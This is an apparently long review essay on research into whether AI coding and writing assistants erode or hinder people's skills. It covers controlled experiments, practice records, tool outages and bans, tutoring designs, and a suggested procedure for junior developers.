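After adjusting for the task and the participants' backgrounds, the researchers estimated that people needed 22% less time per mistake in code they had written themselves than in code they had produced with AI. The interval runs from about 1% to 38%, so the difference is only just significant. People's advantage with AI-assisted code over code they had never seen was larger and much clearer. Prompting a model and fitting its answers into a program evidently teach people something about the resulting code.

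In this experiment the debt was small compared with the time saved. Writing the program took about 24 minutes and 41 seconds by hand and 14 minutes and 31 seconds with AI. Participants saved about ten minutes of writing but lost half a minute when searching for mistakes. They also missed about one more mistake for every three programs. Whether the time saved is worth it depends on how much harm a missed mistake does. Each program was a single method, a named block of code that does one job. Oertel and colleagues did not test whether the debt grows in a large system, where a developer may have to connect dozens of methods.

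Memory explains part of the result. Participants said they recognised 59% of the mistakes they found in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in the AI-assisted code. That advantage may fade over months as everyone forgets the code. Five participants also said they knew where to look because of mistakes they had made while programming, which fits Shen and Tamkin's explanation of the gap in debugging.

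Some participants knew that they understood the AI-assisted code less well. Of the 33 who rated their understanding of both programs, 12 rated their own code higher, three rated the AI-assisted code higher, and 18 saw no difference. Higher ratings were associated with faster searches. Participants did not use the time they saved with AI to check more carefully, and they ran and tested their programs in much the same ways whether or not they had used it. Ten admitted to checking the generated code only superficially, and one described being done as soon as the tests passed.

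A larger experiment used longer tasks and let people look at their code while answering. Alimena (2026), in *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era*, reports that the share of correct answers fell by 12.5 percentage points. The original paper, *More Code, Less Understanding?* by Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, also gives a smaller estimate. The 69 participants (34 bachelor's students, 13 master's students, eight researchers and 14 professional developers) each did one task with any AI tools they liked and one without AI, with up to 75 minutes for each. OpenAI's o1 model then wrote questions about each person's code, such as where the program performed a certain check, and the study team removed the trivial or meaningless ones.

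AI raised the median share of the task completed from 35% to 84%. The figure of 12.5 is the difference between the median share of correct answers without AI (100%) and with it (87.5%). Because most people answered nearly everything correctly, the medians are a poor measure of the size of the difference. The researchers' statistical model, which uses every answer, gives a better estimate of the average loss, about 6 percentage points, with an interval from 1 to 11.

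Even this comparison is not quite fair, because people without AI had usually finished much less of the task and so answered questions about a simpler program. The statistical model adjusts for the number of lines, but programs of equal length can differ greatly in how hard they are to explain.

### Beginners who lost nothing

The main contrary evidence comes from an experiment with real beginners, reported by Kazemitabaar (2023) in *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*. The 69 participants, aged 10 to 17, were learning Python for the first time. They worked through 45 code-writing tasks, each followed by a task in modifying code by hand. Half could use Codex, an early OpenAI model, for the writing tasks. The Codex group completed 15% more of these tasks than the others, and their scores were 1.8 times as high. They did no worse at modifying code. On tests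 a week later they did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant.

The University of Toronto, where the researchers worked, announced that AI code generators are "not detrimental to learning", but a single non-significant result can't establish that in general. Still, a loss as large as the one in the Trio experiment looks unlikely for these pupils. If two groups of this size scored exactly the same, the 95% interval for the effect would run from about d = −0.48 to 0.48, and the actual difference slightly favoured Codex. Balepur and colleagues cite the study as evidence that AI tools harm learning, but it did not find harm.

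Some small experiments with older programmers have also found no clear loss. Oertel and colleagues mention two. Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI among 21 people, and Qiao and colleagues found that 15 people completed more work with Copilot but understood the existing code no better. These results are weak evidence that AI does no harm. An experiment that splits 21 people into two groups has only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the Trio experiment, and one with ten people has about an 18% chance.

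### Why the results differ

The experiments tested different things, and the size of the loss seems to depend on the task and whether people could see the code.

| Study | Comparison | Test | Result with more AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Chat assistant or web search | Quiz on a new library | 15 points lower out of 100 |
| Bergh and Vassar | ChatGPT or web search | Questions about the tasks, code hidden | 12 points lower |
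| Balepur and colleagues | Agent or limited chatbot | Questions on own code, mostly hidden | Much lower, d above 0.8 |
| Oertel and colleagues | Chat assistant or no AI | Finding planted mistakes, code visible | 8.5 points fewer found |
| Martin-Lopez and colleagues | Any AI tools or no AI | Questions on own code, code visible | About 6 points lower |
| Kazemitabaar | Codex or no AI | Python tests a week later | Slightly higher, not significant |

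Points on different quizzes are not strictly comparable, because a hard quiz spreads scores out more than an easy one. Still, it makes sense that the losses look smaller where people could read the code while answering, because they could make up for some of what they had missed. Developers can usually read the code at work too, so a quiz that hides it is stricter than most jobs, but it is closer to a written exam or a meeting in which a colleague asks why the program does what it does.

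Practice by hand is a likely reason why the beginners in the Codex experiment lost nothing. After every task they did with AI, they had to change some code without it, so they could not get through the course by copying. Codex may also have given them working examples to learn from. In the Trio experiment, people could finish both tasks without writing a line themselves, and then went straight to the quiz. If this explanation is right, a teacher can allow AI for some exercises with little harm to learning, as long as students regularly do similar work unaided. The Codex experiment did not test this directly, because no group used Codex without the tasks by hand.

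Expecting a test may also reduce the harm to memory. Oertel and colleagues describe three experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, each with 172 people, on handing mental work to a device. People who did so performed better at the time but worse on a surprise memory test. When they knew about the test in advance but still had to use the device, the harm almost disappeared. Oertel and colleagues therefore hid the purpose of their own experiment until the programming was over. The UNSW students may have expected some kind of test, because the advertisement mentioned a follow-up after 48 hours, but they still remembered less with ChatGPT. A warning is therefore unlikely to be a complete remedy. Teachers can easily give one, but developers at work are rarely warned which piece of code will fail.

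People also differ in how much thinking they leave to the tool. Among the UNSW students with ChatGPT, 15 pasted in the instructions and accepted the solution, while 14 wrote the code themselves and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it. Oertel and colleagues found that people who kept more of the model's code, and who copied more of the task description into their prompts, took longer to find mistakes afterwards. An average across these habits can be large or small depending on who is in the sample.

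The task can also force people to think. Anderson, Vaz Pereira and colleagues (*ChatGPT*, 2026) watched ten advanced student developers, five of whom had ChatGPT, make a change that affected five files in a 35,000-line system. The researchers listed 25 kinds of problem-solving behaviour, such as forming a hypothesis or deciding on a plan, and saw all 25 in both groups. The assistant was a chat window outside the code editor, so its users still had to find the relevant files and decide what to paste. An agent that searches the files itself would remove much of that work.

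None of this proves that using AI carefully protects understanding. The pattern could be a selection effect, because stronger programmers may be more likely to write their own code and ask the tool only for advice.

### Comparing novices with experts

The experiments do not establish that novices lose more understanding than experts, even though novices have more to learn from each task. In the experiment by Martin-Lopez and colleagues, the bachelor's students showed almost no loss, averaging 82% correct answers with AI and 85% without it. The master's students showed the largest loss, averaging 62% with AI and 75% without it. But the groups did different tasks. Some of the bachelor's students worked on web programs that left few design choices to ask about, so their questions may have been too easy to reveal a gap.

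The figure for the master's students is also less reliable than it looks. On one task, writing a set of tests for a program that manages films, those with AI averaged 55% and those without it 93%, but only 12 students did this task, about six in each condition. Judging from the published averages, the order was reversed on their other work, at roughly 68% with AI and 60% without. Because each student switched conditions between tasks, the students who did badly on the film task with AI were the same ones who did badly on the other task without it. Much of the 38-point gap may therefore reflect which students were in each group.

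Balepur and colleagues found that, among students using an agent, those who knew less about web programming submitted pages as accurate as those of more knowledgeable students but understood them less well. Knowledge also predicted understanding among chatbot users, so this result is not evidence that agents widen the gap in understanding.

The results of the beginners' experiment hint that the least prepared pupils benefit least. Pupils who had scored higher on an initial test of Scratch, a language in which children build programs by dragging blocks together, did significantly better on the later tests if they had used Codex. They may have recognised things in the generated Python that they already knew how to do in Scratch, while other pupils found the code entirely unfamiliar. However, this finding comes from part of one small sample, and all the pupils were beginners using a model from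 several years ago.

Settling the question would require an experiment with far more people than any of these. Suppose AI lowers novices' scores by d = 0.8 and experts' by d = 0.4. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 196 people in each of four groups (novices and experts, with and without AI), or nearly 800 in all.

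## Tracking skill over months and when the tool is taken away

Most of the tests described so far took place within an hour or two of the work, and the latest took place a week after it. They can show that people learned less with AI, as the 48-hour recall test in Sydney did, but not that anyone lost an ability, because that takes time and researchers would need to know how good people were beforehand.

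### Losing a skill and never gaining it

Suppose an experienced developer and a junior each take an unaided test, work for six months, and then take a similar test. The table gives invented scores out of 100.

| | At the start | Six months later, without AI | Six months later, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced developer | 80 | 80 | 72 |
| Junior developer | 30 | 60 | 45 |

With AI, the experienced developer loses eight points, which is skill erosion. The junior gains 15 points but would have gained 30 without AI, which is a failure of skill formation. Testing people only at the end would show that the AI users were behind in both cases, but not that only the experienced developer had got worse. If researchers tested people twice but had no comparison group, they would see the junior improve and might conclude that AI had done no harm.

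The Next Web's *Never-skilling* calls these two problems deskilling and never-skilling. It takes "never-skilling" from a Nature Medicine article, which also uses "mis-skilling" for when trainees accept an AI tool's mistake and remember it as fact. According to that article, there is not yet direct evidence of these problems in medical training.

Reports often confuse losing a skill with never forming it. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, uses the Trio experiment as evidence that AI degrades software engineers' abilities, but the experiment's participants had no knowledge of Trio to lose. Yao uses "erosion" for skills that never form.

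Researchers can look for either problem by following people's practice records over years, by testing people without the tool before and after months of use, or by studying what happens when an outage or a ban takes the tool away. A drop in output when the tool is removed doesn't necessarily mean lost skill. Suppose a worker handled 10 customers a day before getting an AI tool, 14 with it and 12 during an outage. The worker was still doing better than before during the outage. Only a figure below 10 would suggest lost skill.

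### Years of practice records

Codeforces is a website where anyone can practise programming puzzles and enter timed contests, which give each user a rating like a chess player's. Yao followed 10,419 of its users from 2018 to 2025. Of these, 2,480 had also competed in the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), which is for university teams of three, or the International Olympiad in Informatics, which is for individuals. Both contests normally hold their finals in person, under supervision and without outside help, so contestants cannot use AI. The other 7,939 users had all reached a rating of at least 1,400, so they were not complete beginners either.

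Codeforces does not record who uses AI, so Yao inferred it from three habits: solving more problems at the first attempt, needing fewer attempts per solved problem, and retrying less often within 30 minutes of a wrong answer. A generated solution often passes first time, and when it fails, the user may struggle to debug code they did not write. Before AI tools arrived, higher-rated users showed these habits slightly less than others did, which suggests that the habits are not just signs of a strong programmer.

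Even so, these habits may not reflect AI use. People who joined after Copilot's release in 2021 moved further towards the habits than people who had joined by 2018. But established users did not change abruptly when ChatGPT came out, and people who joined between 2019 and Copilot's release had habits much like those of later joiners at the same stage of their contest careers. The gap between early and late joiners was also largest on fairly hard problems, and there was no gap on the easiest problems, where AI was most likely to give a correct answer.

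Yao combined the three habits into one score. Among 5,283 active users who had not reached either final, people whose score was one standard deviation higher gained about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release. This shortfall is small compared with the average gain of about 300 points. By the usual formula for such ratings, an 18-point lead gives a player about a 53% chance of beating their opponent. Among 1,407 active finalists, the score had no clear link with rating gains.

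Codeforces ratings are an imperfect measure of unaided skill because nobody supervises the contests. The site banned AI in them in September 2024 but cannot enforce the ban. The ICPC finals are a better test. Among finalists who had started after Copilot's release, those whose practice had shifted further towards the AI-like habits were on teams that did slightly better. A shift one standard deviation larger was associated with about 0.12 more problems solved, compared with an average of 4.8 (p = 0.055). That estimate comes from only 67 people, and all three members of a team share one score. The Olympiad results were in the same direction but too noisy to add much evidence.

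Yao proposes that the qualifying rounds, which also restrict outside help, screen out people who let AI do their practice for them. Most of those who get through use AI but still put in the effort themselves. This would explain why the same habits are associated with slower progress on the open site and better results in the finals.

However, coaching could also protect finalists, however they use AI, and some people on the open site may have stopped retrying because they lost interest. More finalists than other users (43% compared with 34%) were excluded because they practised too little after ChatGPT's release. Under the most pessimistic assumption about the excluded users, the difference between the two groups nearly disappears.

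Another of Yao's results makes it less likely that AI caused the slower progress. On the open site, users whose habits shifted most did not gain less than others, although users whose practice was more AI-like did. Yao accepts that the data do not establish that AI practice harms skill in the long run. They are consistent with some users building somewhat less skill, and they provide very little evidence on whether people lose skills they already had.

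Evidence from a larger set of records, covering students in general, is more worrying. *PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on problems that AI could answer, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered.

### Unaided tests after months of use

A trial with patent lawyers comes closer to the ideal design. According to the AEA RCT Registry's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, junior and expert lawyers were to draft parts of patents and criticise existing drafts, with and without AI, then repeat the exercise three months later. Raters would judge the work without knowing who had used AI. Autor and colleagues published the results in September 2026, and Yao's summary reports that AI improved the drafts lawyers wrote with it. It also reports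 that when the lawyers later worked without AI, seniors who had used it did better than the comparison group, but juniors on average did not.

Juniors who had used AI were more likely than other juniors to produce either poor or good work, which the average does not show. Autor and colleagues think AI sped up learning for some and replaced it for others. They suggest that people may need a foundation of expertise before they can learn much from AI-assisted work. If that also applies to programming, a manager cannot tell from an average effect of zero whether a particular junior is benefiting.

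The best-known evidence of skill erosion comes from doctors in Poland who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. They began using an AI system that flags adenomas, a type of precancerous growth, but had it only on some days. Lenharo reports that in the three months before they got the system, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI.

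This was an observational study, so differences between the patients could explain part of the drop. The researchers suggest that regular use of AI makes doctors less motivated and less focused when they work without it. In that case, the doctors may have kept the skill but applied it less carefully. Accountants in an earlier study seem to have lost knowledge. They had used automated software (not AI) for more than a decade, and when it was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

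### Call-centre workers during outages

The main evidence that people can learn from AI assistance comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 text-chat support agents at a business software company. The company gradually introduced a tool that suggested replies, which agents could send, edit or ignore. The tool was based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model.

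With the tool, workers resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. As in Noy and Zhang's writing experiment, the less skilled gained most. Productivity rose by 36% among the least skilled fifth of workers and did not clearly change among the most skilled fifth, whose resolution rates and customer ratings fell slightly. Gains were also largest for people in their first month, while those with more than a year in the job resolved no more problems per hour than before. New workers who had the tool from their first day reached 2.5 problems per hour in two months, while those without it started at about 1.8 and took eight to ten months to reach the same rate.

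That faster start could have come entirely from the tool, with the workers learning nothing. To find out, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at outages of the tool, which lasted from a few minutes to a few hours. Even without suggestions, workers took 15–25% less time per chat than before the tool was introduced. The saving was small in outages one month after a worker got the tool and larger in those after three months. Only workers who had followed the suggestions closely in their first month with the tool showed this improvement.

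These estimates are noisy because outages were rare. The saving during outages was also at least as large as the 10–15% saving when the tool was working, which would be strange if the suggestions were still helping. Perhaps customers brought easier problems during outages. Some workers may also have kept receiving suggestions, since an outage did not always affect everyone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could measure only how long each chat lasted, not whether it solved the customer's problem.

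Learning is still a good explanation, because the saving grew with exposure and appeared only among workers who had tried the suggestions. These workers also had plenty of chances to practise, since they ran every conversation themselves and followed only 38% of the suggestions on average. When they followed one, they immediately saw how the customer reacted. Their previous training had been a short weekly session in which a manager commented on a few chats.

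The beginners who learned Python with Codex had a similar mix of help and practice. Chess players who train with computers also get this mix, because the computer replaces the opponent but the player still chooses every move. Yao cites a study in which this training raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. A coding agent that writes a whole feature leaves a novice much less to do, so the call-centre result may not carry over to that way of working.

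It may not carry over to every call centre either. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that AI improved conversations with customers but did not resolve more of their problems, and that it disrupted the work of the best staff.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT because of privacy concerns, and the ban lasted until late April. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) compared GitHub users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain, over 36,000 in total, during the four working days before the ban and the first four after it began. They classed users as less experienced if their GitHub accounts dated from 2017 or later.

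Less experienced users seemed to do better without ChatGPT. The chance that they did any productive work on GitHub on a given day rose by 1.9 percentage points from an average of about 23%, though this estimate is only borderline significant. There was clearer evidence that project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced users' overall output did not clearly change, but they may have closed fewer issues (bug reports and feature requests).

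Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving less experienced programmers faulty answers that took a long time to fix, or that it was simply a distraction. The result differs from the trials in which novices gained most from autocomplete. It may apply more to ChatGPT in early 2023 than to AI tools in general, because Italians could still use Copilot during the ban. Many could also reach ChatGPT by disguising their location. Account age is also only a rough guide to experience, since a veteran programmer may have joined GitHub late.

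Other analyses of the same ban found harm. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that Italian developers' productivity fell by 6.4% while the ban lasted. An earlier version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported that developers affiliated with an organisation were 50% less likely to publish a release in the first two working days of the ban.

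The studies used different measures and periods, which may explain much of the disagreement. In each study, anything else that affected Italian programmers in those weeks would look like an effect of the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no similar pattern in the week before Easter in 2022, so an ordinary pre-holiday slowdown is unlikely to explain their result.

None of these comparisons can show whether ChatGPT had eroded anyone's skill. They compare output during the ban with output just before it, when people already had ChatGPT, so a fall in output would show only that the tool had been useful. ChatGPT had also been available for just four months, and if less experienced users really did get more done without it, they cannot have become very dependent on it.

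### Gains that disappear with the tool

People can also do much better work with AI, then do no better than others once it is taken away. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues tested this in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, with consultants at Boston Consulting Group in spring 2024. More than 60% had never written code or knew only the basics. The researchers randomly assigned them either to use GPT-4 after a short training session, or to work without AI after training in web search and sites such as Stack Overflow. Each consultant had 90 minutes for each of two data science tasks. Of the 573 people who began, 487 finished.

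Consultants with GPT-4 scored 49 percentage points higher than those without it on a Python coding task, 20 points higher on statistics and 18 points higher on building a predictive model. On the Python task, they did about as well as the firm's own data scientists working without AI. Afterwards, everyone answered technical questions without ChatGPT, and those who had used it did no better than the others.

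They did no worse either, unlike the AI users in the Trio experiment. One possible reason is that the comparison group struggled so much. On the Python task, consultants without AI scored 63 points below the data scientists on average, and none got everything right. In the Trio experiment, most people without AI worked through their errors and finished. People may learn less from trying to solve a problem when they never get far enough to see what they did wrong. A complete beginner working without AI may learn very little, at least in an afternoon.

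Wu and colleagues studied what happens when people move from AI-assisted work to a different task without AI. In four experiments, which they describe in the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research*, more than 3,500 people did tasks such as writing performance reviews and drafting emails. AI improved the work people did with it, but the improvement did not carry over to the next task. Dataconomy's *Is your super helpful generative AI partner secretly making your job boring* (2025) adds that some people who had used AI then did slightly worse than those who never had.

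Using ChatGPT once would not make someone forget how to write an email, so this is not evidence of skill erosion. The effect on motivation may matter more. After switching to unaided work, people who had used AI reported on average 11% less interest and enjoyment and 20% more boredom. If the same happens to programmers, they may avoid working without AI and gradually lose practice. Wu and colleagues did not follow participants long enough to test this.

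Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), who introduced the term "cognitive debt", studied the same people over several sessions. They measured the electrical brain activity of 54 people writing essays. According to Oertel and colleagues' summary, ChatGPT users showed the weakest connections between brain regions and felt the least ownership of their essays. They also remained less engaged when they later wrote without ChatGPT.

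Only 18 people, a third of the original group, took part in that final session. That is too few for a reliable estimate, and those who came back may have differed from those who did not. Weaker brain connectivity also does not directly measure writing skill, because someone may need less effort when part of the work is already done. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, argue for a more cautious interpretation. The study is a reason to test whether regular AI use weakens people's writing, but it does not show that this happens.

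### How much is known about developers

There is very little long-run evidence on software developers. Yao's records cover years, but they come from competitive programmers and do not show directly who used AI. The Italian studies include working developers but cover a short ban and measure output, not skill. No study described here randomly assigned developers to work for months with or without AI and then tested both groups unaided. The evidence that AI can prevent novices from forming a skill comes mainly from short experiments, and the evidence that it can erode an experienced professional's skill comes mainly from medicine.

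A long trial would be hard to run because many developers no longer want to work without AI, as METR found. Bans have also become less informative. Most of the developers in Hua's study who lost Claude Fable 5 switched to another model, so the export order did not show how well they could work alone.

The number of people needed is less of an obstacle. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fairly small loss of d = 0.3, researchers would need about 175 developers in each group if they tested them only at the end. Testing everyone at the start as well would remove much of the variation between people. If scores on the two tests correlated at 0.7, the number needed would fall by 0.7², or 49%, to about 90 per group. If half dropped out over the months, researchers would have to recruit about 180 per group, or 360 in all, which is fewer than began the experiment at Boston Consulting Group.

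## Choosing how inexperienced developers use the tool

Teachers and managers can't wait for a long trial before deciding how novices may use these tools. In the Trio experiment, developers with a chat assistant learned less on average, but some did very well. Shen and Tamkin used the screen recordings to sort the AI users into six groups by what they asked and how they spent their time.

| Way of using the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
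|---|---|---|---|
| Got code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had the assistant debug or check code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The groups cover 24 of the 26 people who had the assistant. Anthropic reports an average score of about 65% for people without AI, so the seven people who asked only about concepts did as well as that group. These seven wrote their own code, ran into many errors and fixed them alone, yet they needed only two and a half minutes more than the people who delegated everything. If their way of working caused their scores, it would protect learning while adding very little time.

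### Why the six groups are only a hint

Access to the assistant was random, but participants chose how to use it. Yao therefore treats the average loss as an effect of AI, and the differences between groups who used it in different ways as descriptive. Those differences may be selection effects. Someone who already understands asynchronous programming can ask good questions about it and would probably do well on the quiz anyway, while someone who is lost may repeatedly ask the assistant to fix the code.

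The groups are also tiny. If one of the two people in the top row had scored 20 points lower, the group's average would have been 76%.

The patterns also separate high and low scores more sharply than one would expect. The twelve people in the top three rows averaged 69% on the quiz, and the twelve in the bottom three averaged 33%, a gap of about 36 points. The published effect size suggests that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 21 points. With that spread, ranking people by score alone and splitting the list in half would give a gap of about 33 points. Shen and Tamkin defined the patterns by behaviour, not by score, but they did so after the experiment, and categories made to fit 24 people seldom fit a new group as well.

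Asking for explanations was not enough by itself. Of the 25 AI users with a recording, 21 asked for at least one, and the group still averaged about 50%.

### Hints instead of answers

Researchers can avoid the problem of people choosing their own habits by randomly assigning them to different versions of a tool. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that did this with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without books or computers. During practice, some classes had only books and notes, some had a plain chat assistant running on GPT-4, and some had a version that gave hints. This table uses figures from an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, and gives scores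 out of 100.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain GPT-4 | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT-4 with hints | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The paper reports these differences as percentages of the scores with books and notes. Practice scores were 48% higher with plain GPT-4 and 127% higher with the hint version, while exam scores were 17% lower with plain GPT-4. That loss is 5.4 points out of 100 (interval about 1 to 10), a small effect by Cohen's standards (d of about 0.2). The interval for the hint version's effect on exam scores runs from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 2.

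The hint version had two safeguards. Teachers wrote out the solution and common mistakes for each practice problem so that the model would not mislead students, and the model was instructed not to give the answer away. Mistakes by plain GPT-4 do not seem to explain why its users did badly on the exam. It solved the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time, but when it made more logical errors on a practice problem, its users did not do clearly worse on the matching exam question. Their most common message was "What is the answer?" Bastani and colleagues conclude that the harm came mainly from using the tool as a crutch, in which case a more accurate model would not remove it.

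The safeguards largely prevented the loss but did not improve exam results. Pupils with hints more than doubled their practice scores, then did no better in the exam than pupils with books, although they believed they had. The exam came straight after practice, so it is weak evidence of what they remembered weeks later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* adds that the researchers assigned pupils different interfaces but did not control how they thought, so the trial suggests but does not establish why the hints worked.

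*GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes* (Vanzo, 2025) reports more favourable results from another school trial, in which GPT-4 sessions replaced ordinary homework in four high-school classes. Pupils learned no less than with ordinary homework, and one group learned significantly more.

### Four teaching assistants for programming

Withholding answers can also hinder students. Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, randomly assigned students in an introductory Python course to one of four AI teaching assistants. All four ran on GPT-4o and were instructed not to give complete solutions. Two gave short, direct explanations, and the other two were Socratic, replying only with guiding questions. One assistant of each kind could see the problem and the student's code. The 132 students in the analysis wrote one function and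 debugged two, then explained one of the bugs.

| Assistant | Rating for help with finishing, out of 5 | Messages per problem | Explained the bug fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, could see the code | 4.27 | 4.1 | 67% |
| Direct, could not see it | 4.16 | 4.7 | 61% |
| Socratic, could see the code | 3.53 | 5.1 | 48% |
| Socratic, could not see it | 4.12 | 11.1 | 50% |

The differences in ratings and in the number of messages are statistically significant, but the differences in explanations are not. Overall, about 64% of students with a direct assistant explained the bug fully, compared with 49% of those with a Socratic one. The interval for that difference is about −2 to 32 points, so the Socratic assistant's guiding questions may have made understanding worse and are unlikely to have made it much better.

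Among students whose Socratic assistant could see their code, 23% also used another chatbot, compared with 9–15% in the other groups. This difference could be chance. Most students who gave reasons said their assistant did not help enough, and one called it "super rigid". In the Turkish school, staff in the room stopped pupils from opening other programs, but Eastwood's students had a week to finish and could leave the approved tool whenever it frustrated them.

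The trial had no group with an unrestricted chatbot and no group without AI, so it compares ways of withholding solutions but does not test whether withholding them helps. It also excluded students who never used their assistant, which could hide the strongest reactions. Guiding questions can work. Eastwood and colleagues cite a study by Tran and colleagues in which slower, Socratic conversations led to greater learning gains, particularly for students who knew less at the start. A sensible compromise is an assistant that asks a question first and explains directly when the student is stuck, though the trial did not test one.

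### Limiting the tool or using it carefully

In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, students with a more strictly limited chatbot understood their websites' code much better than students with a coding agent, but disliked the restriction. When asked how much they would want each tool for new tasks, they rated the agent 3.9 out of 5 and their own chatbot 2.7.

Seven students accepted the agent's changes one file at a time and averaged 78% on the questions about their code. Six others averaged 62%. They sometimes typed their next prompt without reviewing the last changes, and sending it accepted those changes automatically. Some of that gap is probably prior knowledge, because the careful group had also done better on the web programming test beforehand (71% compared with 60%). But even these better-prepared students averaged less than the chatbot users, so reading an agent's code closely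 seems to be a weaker way to get to know it than writing it.

Balepur and colleagues also looked at what people typed. Nine students turned the requirements into technical instructions, for instance by naming the page element that should show a message, and averaged 74%. The 25 who pasted in requirements averaged 65%. Six asked the agent to explain the project and averaged 64%, whereas people who asked for explanations in the Trio experiment scored high. These groups overlap and are too small to support firm conclusions, but the result makes "ask for an explanation" look less dependable as a rule on its own.

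### What juniors do at work

Interviews give a better idea of which rules developers follow at work. Bastos and Ribeiro (2026), in *Verification-Conditioned Use*, spoke to 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil. The developers' main rule was to use AI for work they could check. They used it for page layouts, tests and forgotten syntax, and handled architecture and business rules (such as how a bank calculates a fee) themselves. One developer broke this rule on a financial product by letting AI write a business rule he had not mastered. The client noticed the mistake, and the team had to roll back operations. His company already set deadlines on the assumption that developers would use AI.

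People may describe their habits as better than they are. Nearly all of the 13 said that AI creates dependence, but nearly all denied being dependent themselves.

In *From Junior to Senior*, Feng, Yun and Wang (2026) had ten engineers with no more than a year's experience use Cursor to debug an unfamiliar web application. The engineers had 30 minutes to find three bugs that produced no error messages, and five of them fixed all three. Several relied on Cursor more than they said they would have with more time, so a rule that developers use AI only for work they can check may be hardest to follow close to a deadline.

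Neither extreme worked well. One junior who relied heavily on the agent fixed only one of the three bugs and compared working that way to "free-falling". Another, who knew little JavaScript, asked mostly about concepts and fixed none. The people who did well with concept questions in the Trio experiment already programmed in Python every week, and a novice without that experience may not be able to turn an explanation into working code. A third junior let the agent fix all three bugs, then asked how the fixes worked and took notes. That took 26 minutes, about twice the time of the fastest person who finished.

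The juniors' average confidence in coding without AI fell from 3.9 to 3.3 out of 5 after the task. Five senior engineers then reviewed the juniors' code and prompts without knowing who had written them. They liked it when juniors made small requests and asked questions before any change. One described a "prompting spiral" in which a junior kept asking for fixes without reading the results.

Mentors find it harder to judge newcomers from their code now that newcomers can use AI. In *Mentorship, Interrupted*, Xing, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied Google Summer of Code, in which Google pays newcomers to work on open-source projects under a mentor. They read discussions on the mentors' mailing list and interviewed 15 mentors and organisers. One mentor chose an applicant with a convincing proposal, then found that the applicant didn't know how to use Git, the standard tool for recording changes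 to code. Another asked contributors why they had made a change and got an AI-generated answer.

Some organisations banned AI for certain work, but mentors found it nearly impossible to prove whether a person or AI had written a piece of code. Requiring contributors to understand their code was easier to enforce, because a mentor could ask "How did you check it?" and teach in the same conversation. Xing and colleagues, three of whom work at Google, did not interview the newcomers, and mailing lists attract people with complaints. However, the difference in how easily the two kinds of rule can be enforced does not depend on how common the complaints are.

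### A procedure for a team

Randomised trials support only parts of the following procedure, and no study has tested it as a whole. It suits a junior developer who can already write simple programs, and a teacher could adapt it for a course.

Start by sorting tasks into those done for output and those done for learning. A task belongs in the second group if the junior will need the skill again or will have to maintain the code. Here is how a junior on an invented payments team might sort a week's work:

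| Task | Purpose | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rename a field in 40 files | Output | An agent makes the change, and tests check it |
| Write a script to use once | Output | An agent writes it, and the junior checks the result |
| Change the refund rules for the first time | Learning | The junior tries first, then asks for help |
| Fix a bug in code the junior will maintain | Learning | The junior looks for the cause before asking |

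The case for sorting tasks into learning tasks and output tasks rests on trials in which AI improved the work but not the learning, and on juniors' own accounts of what they delegate. Sorting takes some planning and slows the work somewhat. If learning tasks take a junior ten hours a week, and unrestricted AI would have cut that by 20%, the team gives up at most about two hours a week. The sorting has failed if every task becomes an output task whenever a deadline approaches. A manager who sets deadlines on the assumption that AI will do the work has in effect already made the tasks output tasks.

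On a learning task, the junior developer makes an attempt before opening the AI tool. Most of the support for this is indirect. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication themselves, with AI assessing and guiding them, and improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. Some teachers in *Exploring Teacher-Chatbot Interaction and Affect in Block-Based Programming* (2026) also wanted pupils to try things out before they got a chatbot, but this is only their opinion. The order may matter less than the practice, because the children who learned Python with Codex did their unaided tasks after the AI-assisted ones and showed no loss.

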